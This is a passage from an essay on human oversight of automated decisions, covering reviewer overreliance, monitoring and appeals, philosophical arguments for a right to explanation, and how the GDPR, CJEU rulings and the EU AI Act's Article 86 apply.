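Many rules require a person to review automated outputs regardless of the system's confidence. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that people generally can't do what the policies require. Requiring a reviewer can make matters worse, because it gives agencies a reason to adopt faulty systems and someone to blame when those systems fail.

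Buijsman describes a study that supports Green's concern, in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time spent less time on the task, clicked on less of the material and did worse overall than those whose AI was right 75% of the time. A more accurate system can therefore weaken the human check on it, as the laboratory experiments on overreliance would lead us to expect.

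Reviewers do sometimes catch errors in real work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Staff who decided which reports to investigate were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They could compare the score with other information, including what the caller had told them.

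The two studies differ in too many ways to show exactly what makes review work. But reviewers need evidence to check an output against, and the time and authority to act on what they find. Green proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system, and letting the public review that evidence. An agency could test its oversight by slipping known errors into the reviewers' work and counting how many they correct. It should also count how many correct outputs they overturn.

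Buijsman describes another Swedish breast-screening study that made the check independent. One radiologist and one AI system each assessed the mammograms, and a flag from either could lead to follow-up. The radiologist didn't see the AI's assessment first, so she couldn't simply agree with it. The second check helps only if the two tend to miss different cancers. When each misses 20% of cancers, they both miss 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% if they miss the same ones.

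### Monitoring and appeal

Monitoring can catch problems that arise after validation if they leave a trace in the records. The jump in recalls after the mammography upgrade would have been obvious within days. If the upgrade had lowered the risk scores instead, the software would have flagged fewer women, and the missed cancers might have taken up to two years to appear. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* recommends that programmes continuously track recalls, the share of recalled women who have cancer, and interval cancers.

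Small numbers make this harder. At the rate in the AI group of the Swedish trial, a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would expect about 16 interval cancers among them. If it had 20, it couldn't tell whether the software had got worse or the increase was due to chance. Clinics would need to pool their figures to detect a change of that size.

Some errors stay hidden unless someone looks for them. A lender could find its wrongful refusals by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. The invented lender from earlier loses $6,000 on a bad loan and earns $1,000 on a good one. If it lends to 100 people who each have a 20% chance of default, it can expect to lose $40,000. In return, it finds out whether its model's predictions are accurate for people below the cut-off. Few lenders would pay for this voluntarily, because the people who would benefit most are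 the applicants they wrongly refuse.

Monitoring can also reveal discrimination without explaining any single decision. Buijsman cites the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who argues that comparing outcomes across groups is enough to identify bias. The Apple Card inquiry made this kind of comparison. Such comparisons require data on group membership, and MASAI, for example, did not collect data on ethnicity.

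An appeal depends on the affected person noticing the error. Someone who receives a refusal knows there is a decision to challenge, but a patient whose sepsis alert never sounded does not. As the health insurance figures showed, even people with a good chance of winning often don't appeal. An appeal can still succeed without an explanation of the first decision if a new reviewer reviews the whole case from the beginning. Appealing is harder for the applicant whose credit file contains a stranger's debt, because she doesn't know which evidence to send.

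Successful appeals are also useful for monitoring, but only if the organisation records why it reversed each decision and looks for patterns. If it just pays the people who complain, the same error will keep affecting people who don't.

### Rare, frequent and fast errors

Rare but severe errors are the hardest to rule out by testing. To be 95% confident that a system makes a fatal mistake in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, a hospital would need about 30,000 test cases without one. Monitoring would detect the problem only after people had died. Chow's rule doesn't help much either. If an error is 20,000 times as bad as a referral, the system should act alone only when it is more than 99.995% confident, and hardly anyone could verify that such a figure was accurate. The better protections are an independent check of every case and limits on what the system can do before that check. An interpretable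 model is especially valuable here because an expert may spot a dangerous rule before it has harmed anyone.

When errors are frequent but small, checking every output isn't worth the effort. Monitoring works well because there are plenty of errors to count. If a company checks a random 1,000 of a million outputs and finds that 5% are wrong, the true rate is probably between about 3.6% and 6.4%. Users also need an easy way to correct or ignore a bad output. But the company has to track totals for each person as well as the overall rate, because a feed can send one vulnerable user many posts that do little harm to other people.

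Fast errors leave no time for review or appeal, so the safeguard has to be automatic, like the trading limits that would have stopped Knight Capital's router. Referring a decision to a person can work if the system can safely wait, for example by holding a suspicious payment until someone has looked at it. But stopping isn't always safe. An insulin pump that shuts down after an unusual reading could harm the patient, so it needs a safe fallback, such as a fixed dose that a doctor has set in advance.

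## When is a person entitled to an explanation?

Testing, referral and monitoring are worth having if they make errors fewer or less harmful. But a woman who is refused a loan may think the lender owes her its reasons even if its system is accurate and knowing the reasons would change nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether she is right. EU law gives people a right to an explanation in some cases, but these aren't always the cases in which they have the most to lose.

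### Do high stakes create a right?

In *Algorithmic decision-making*, Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024) argue that people may have a right to an explanation of even a low-stakes decision about them if it is part of a pattern that matters a great deal. They therefore find the common view that people have this right only for high-stakes decisions, which they call the "Simple Stakes Thesis", too simple.

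Suppose a phone company, an electricity supplier and eight shops all use the same credit score, and each refuses to let a woman pay monthly. Each refusal costs her €40 a year, which hardly seems enough to justify a formal explanation, but together they cost her €400. If they all result from one mistaken entry in her file, a single explanation could be enough to get all ten refusals reversed.

Munch and colleagues accept that their view is harder to apply in practice. In this example, each company sees only its own refusal and can't tell whether it is the first or the tenth. The woman may not realise that the refusals have a common cause. The agency that produces the score is best placed to see the pattern, so it makes more sense for the agency to owe her an explanation than for each company to.

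The idea also needs a limit, since almost any decision looks important when grouped with enough others. A film service's bad suggestions waste millions of hours a year, but that doesn't entitle each viewer to know why one film appeared. One possible limit is to group only decisions that affect the same person.

Grave, irreversible decisions raise a different problem. Suppose a hospital uses a score to decide which of two patients gets its last intensive-care bed, and the other patient dies. The simple thesis supports a right to an explanation because the stakes are so high. But it leaves the purpose of the explanation unclear, since the patient who died can't use it.

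### What a person can do with reasons

Stanford HAI's *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020) introduces the political philosopher's work with examples of banks that refuse credit, landlords who rely on automated background checks and judges who use AI in bail decisions, often with little or no reason given. Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations because they need them for "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their own interests to the institutions that make decisions about them. They need to know the rules in advance so that they can plan, and how the institution applied those rules afterwards so that they can object to mistakes.

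This strongly supports the case of the woman with ten refusals. She will face the same score again next month, so an explanation may be more useful to her than to someone who faces a single, larger refusal. The patient who died can no longer plan, but the family could still use the reasons to hold the hospital to account.

Taylor (2023) thinks in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that information can help even when there is no mistake to correct and nothing the person can change. A person whose health insurer denies a request because of an existing condition can't get rid of the condition, but can look for another insurer or vote for changes to the healthcare system. If the decision came from a lottery, knowing this would at least tell the person that there was nothing more to do.

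*Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge, 2021) bases the right on trust. When people agree to let a company use their data, neither side can foresee everything the company will do with it. Kim and Routledge argue that such consent relies on trust, so the company owes people an explanation afterwards. The argument doesn't depend on high stakes, so it could cover minor refusals too. It is harder to apply to a credit agency that collects data on people who have never dealt with it.

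### Decisions that need reasons

The philosopher Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the need for an explanation should depend on the decision, not on the system that makes it. A defendant who is refused bail needs reasons whether or not the judge used software. A machine's decision needs no explanation if nobody would ask a person to explain the same decision, as with sorting letters by postal code. On this view, there is no general answer to whether AI should be explainable.

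Robbins also argues that people can judge whether a system used acceptable reasons only if they already know which reasons are acceptable. In that case, he says, they could write those reasons into ordinary software and wouldn't need machine learning. He would therefore keep opaque systems away from decisions that require an explanation.

A lender may know that income and missed payments are acceptable grounds for refusing a loan without knowing how much weight each deserves. It can learn the weights from past loans and still tell an applicant which factors counted against her.

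Robbins's rule would also bar an opaque system from choosing who gets the last intensive-care bed, even if trials showed that it saved more lives than doctors' judgement. Alex John London, who compares opaque software to drugs that work for unknown reasons, would presumably object. How the rule applies to the ten small refusals depends on whether each refusal is judged separately or as part of the whole pattern.

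### The burden of explaining

A right to an explanation places a duty on someone else. Taylor, who takes this framing from Vredenburgh, points out that establishing such a right requires showing that the benefits of explanations justify the burden of providing them, not just that explanations are good.

Taylor thinks the burden of explaining decisions may be very heavy, because people want explanations for different purposes. An explanation of a decision should identify the factors that made a difference to it. A loan applicant who wants to reapply needs to know which of these factors she can change. To find out whether the lender treated her fairly, she also needs to know whether it applied the same criteria to other people. Judging whether YouTube's recommendations harm society takes even more information. Taylor argues that explanations good enough for these purposes are often difficult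 or impossible to get from opaque systems, and recommends judging systems by their outcomes instead.

Checking a system's overall outcomes works well for assessing fairness across groups and social harm. The Apple Card inquiry, for example, relied on a comparison of outcomes. Such checks work less well for a loan applicant whose credit file contains a stranger's debt, because one wrong file barely affects the lender's overall results. Giving her an explanation is a small burden for the lender, which only has to tell her that the debt counted against her.

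Other critics object that people ask more of machines than of human decision-makers. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that human reasoning is opaque too. A loan officer may sincerely give reasons that had little to do with her decision, and we usually accept them. If a lender has to meet a higher standard when it uses software, it may go back to a less accurate loan officer.

Taylor cites Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh for the opposite view, that automated systems should be more transparent than people. One fault in a system can affect every applicant, and software is easy to rerun with one input changed. These are good reasons to examine software more closely, but mainly by testing it more. They don't show that a person refused by software deserves a fuller explanation than a person refused by an official, since both may need to correct the same mistake.

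### What triggers the GDPR's protections

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that meet three conditions, which the CJEU set out in the SCHUFA case:

- There is a decision about a person.
- It is "based solely on automated processing", which includes profiling.
- It has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

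The CJEU treats the article as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never objects. An organisation may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

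Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person who asks to "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The severity of a decision matters mainly as a threshold, because the same article applies to any decision that affects someone significantly, whether it concerns a phone contract or a mortgage. Canada's duty to explain individual decisions works in much the same way.

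The CJEU closed a gap in the law by treating SCHUFA's score as a decision in itself. Otherwise OQ would have had no one to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA could have said that it had made no decision, and the bank generally wouldn't have had the details. A loan officer's signature might also have taken the bank's refusal outside Article 22.

Besides giving people access to information, the ruling meant that SCHUFA's scoring was unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The CJEU left it to the German court to check whether a German law on credit scoring provided an exception, which that court doubted. Any such law must also require suitable statistical methods and measures to minimise errors and correct inaccurate data. An explanation is therefore only one of the safeguards the GDPR requires.

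### A ten-euro phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain. The company challenged the order, saying that trade secrecy protected any information beyond what it had already given her. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score showing very good credit, although the phone company had turned her down as a bad risk.

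In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR, but the city authority enforcing the decision was satisfied with what CK had already received. CK challenged this in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert. The expert said that CK should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said she should also get a list of scores covering the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

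The CJEU didn't adopt this list. It held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. A company also can't use its system's complexity as a reason to refuse an explanation.

The CJEU suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. CK could learn from such an explanation what would have got her the contract, but she would need her separate right of access to her data to check whether the entries were correct. The company also had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

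The CJEU ruled that a company can't refuse to disclose information simply by claiming it is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Under this approach, SCHUFA probably could not have decided on its own to withhold the factors that went into OQ's score, though a court might still have let it keep the exact weights secret.

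Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, wrote that no single provision had that name but that the right was not "illusory". *The Right to Explanation* (2025), an article about the AI Act, takes the narrower view that the GDPR mainly gives people information, without a substantive right to a detailed explanation. The CJEU has now recognised "a genuine right to an explanation", but this right requires much less than disclosure of the full algorithm.

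The words "actually applied" require something close to faithfulness. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) argues that post-hoc methods can't provide it because they only approximate what a complex model does, and concludes that fully automated decisions should be limited to interpretable models. This objection is strongest when a lender explains a decision using a second, simpler model that approximates the first. It is weaker for a counterfactual, which the lender can check by changing the data and running the real model.

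CK's case also shows that a right to an explanation may be of little use in practice. She was still in court more than five years after an Austrian court found that she should have received a better explanation, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

### What people would do with an explanation

According to the CJEU, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. People may want other things from it. In the Australian survey, the largest group of rejected job applicants wanted to know how their profile would need to change. They were thinking about the next application, so a good counterfactual would have helped them more than a right to appeal.

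Others object to the way the system judges people. In 2018 Reuben Binns and colleagues asked people how they felt about hypothetical automated decisions, such as loan refusals. Their concerns included arbitrary treatment, loss of dignity and being judged on other people's behaviour. One participant complained of "reducing a human being to a percentage". The participants had nothing at stake, so their answers can't show how many would have challenged a real refusal.

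People with different complaints need different kinds of help:

| What the person wants to do | What would help |
|---|---|
| Succeed next time | A change that is possible and would alter the result |
| Correct a wrong entry | The data used and a way to have it changed |
| Object to being judged by what similar people did | Someone with the authority to consider the case individually |

The third complaint applies directly to SCHUFA, which scores people by placing them in groups. A perfectly faithful explanation would confirm that it had scored OQ this way and give her grounds to object, but only someone who could set the score aside could act on her objection.

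### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't require a decision to be fully automated. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, the right applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and the person must consider that effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

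The organisation that used the system must then give clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A loan officer who considered a score along with other evidence would have to explain what part the score played. This might be more useful to an applicant than an explanation of how the software calculated the score, because she could find out whether anyone had considered other evidence.

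The right depends on a list in Annex III of the Act. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) gives CV screening, exam marking and loan assessment as examples. The list also includes certain uses in biometrics, public benefits, life and health insurance, emergency services, policing, migration and the courts. Critical infrastructure is on the list too, but Article 86 excludes it from the right.

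### Did the 2026 amendments postpone Article 86?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but it didn't change the date for Article 86. It postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that duties the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates.

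| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| Main rules for high-risk systems on the Annex III list | 2 December 2027 |
| Main rules for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |

In practice, the right may not help many people yet. Article 6, which sets the rule for classifying a system as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could therefore argue that no system on the Annex III list legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could answer that lawmakers didn't change the date for Article 86 when they changed the others, so they must have meant it to have some effect before then.

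Article 111 creates a larger obstacle. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in use before the main rules start, the Act generally applies to the organisations that supply and use it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. On a plain reading, that exempts every credit-scoring system now in use. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so a bank could buy one in 2028 and still owe no explanation under Article 86. The courts may read the article more narrowly, but for now an applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

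People may also not know that they can ask for an explanation. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system from the list to make or help make decisions about them. That article is among the postponed rules, so the right to an explanation formally began sixteen months before the duty to give the notice that would alert people to it.

### Where the law and severity part

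The table shows how both laws would apply to cases like those discussed earlier if they had all happened in the EU and the AI Act's main rules already applied. The answers are interpretations of the laws' wording, and courts could disagree with some of them.

| Case | Possible harm | Right under the GDPR | Right under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses a €10 phone contract | Usually small | Yes | Possibly, if the effect is significant enough |
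| A bank refuses a loan and almost always follows the score | Moderate to severe | Yes, from the scoring agency | Yes, from the bank |
| A loan officer treats the score as one factor among several | Moderate to severe | Probably not | Yes, from the bank |
| A radiologist misses a cancer after software gives the scan a low score | Possibly fatal | Probably not | Probably not |
| A feed shows a depressed teenager thousands of sad videos | Possibly fatal | Unclear | No |

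Neither law would normally entitle the radiologist's patient to an explanation. A person made the diagnosis, so it wasn't based solely on automated processing. The software would normally count as high-risk under Annex I because it is a medical device, but Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III. That list includes software that decides which emergency patients to see first, so two patients could suffer equally serious harm and only the one in the emergency department would have a right under Article 86. The other might still get answers under national medical law.

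The patient with the missed cancer could try to use the SCHUFA ruling. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. She could argue that this was itself an automated decision, and that having one reader instead of two affected her significantly. But a court might well reject the comparison, because a radiologist still examined every scan, whereas a bank almost always refused an applicant with a low score.

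The law deals least well with harm that no single decision causes. One sad video hardly affects anyone significantly, and social media feeds aren't on the Annex III list. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to deal with the wider risks, but it doesn't entitle the teenager to an explanation of what her feed has shown her. The CJEU has said that "decision" is a broad concept, but that case concerned a single score, and a court would have to go further to treat months of recommendations as one decision.

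Munch and colleagues give a court or a legislature a reason to do that, because their argument takes the pattern into account. The explanation would then have to cover the pattern too, whereas the notices platforms now offer cover only single posts.
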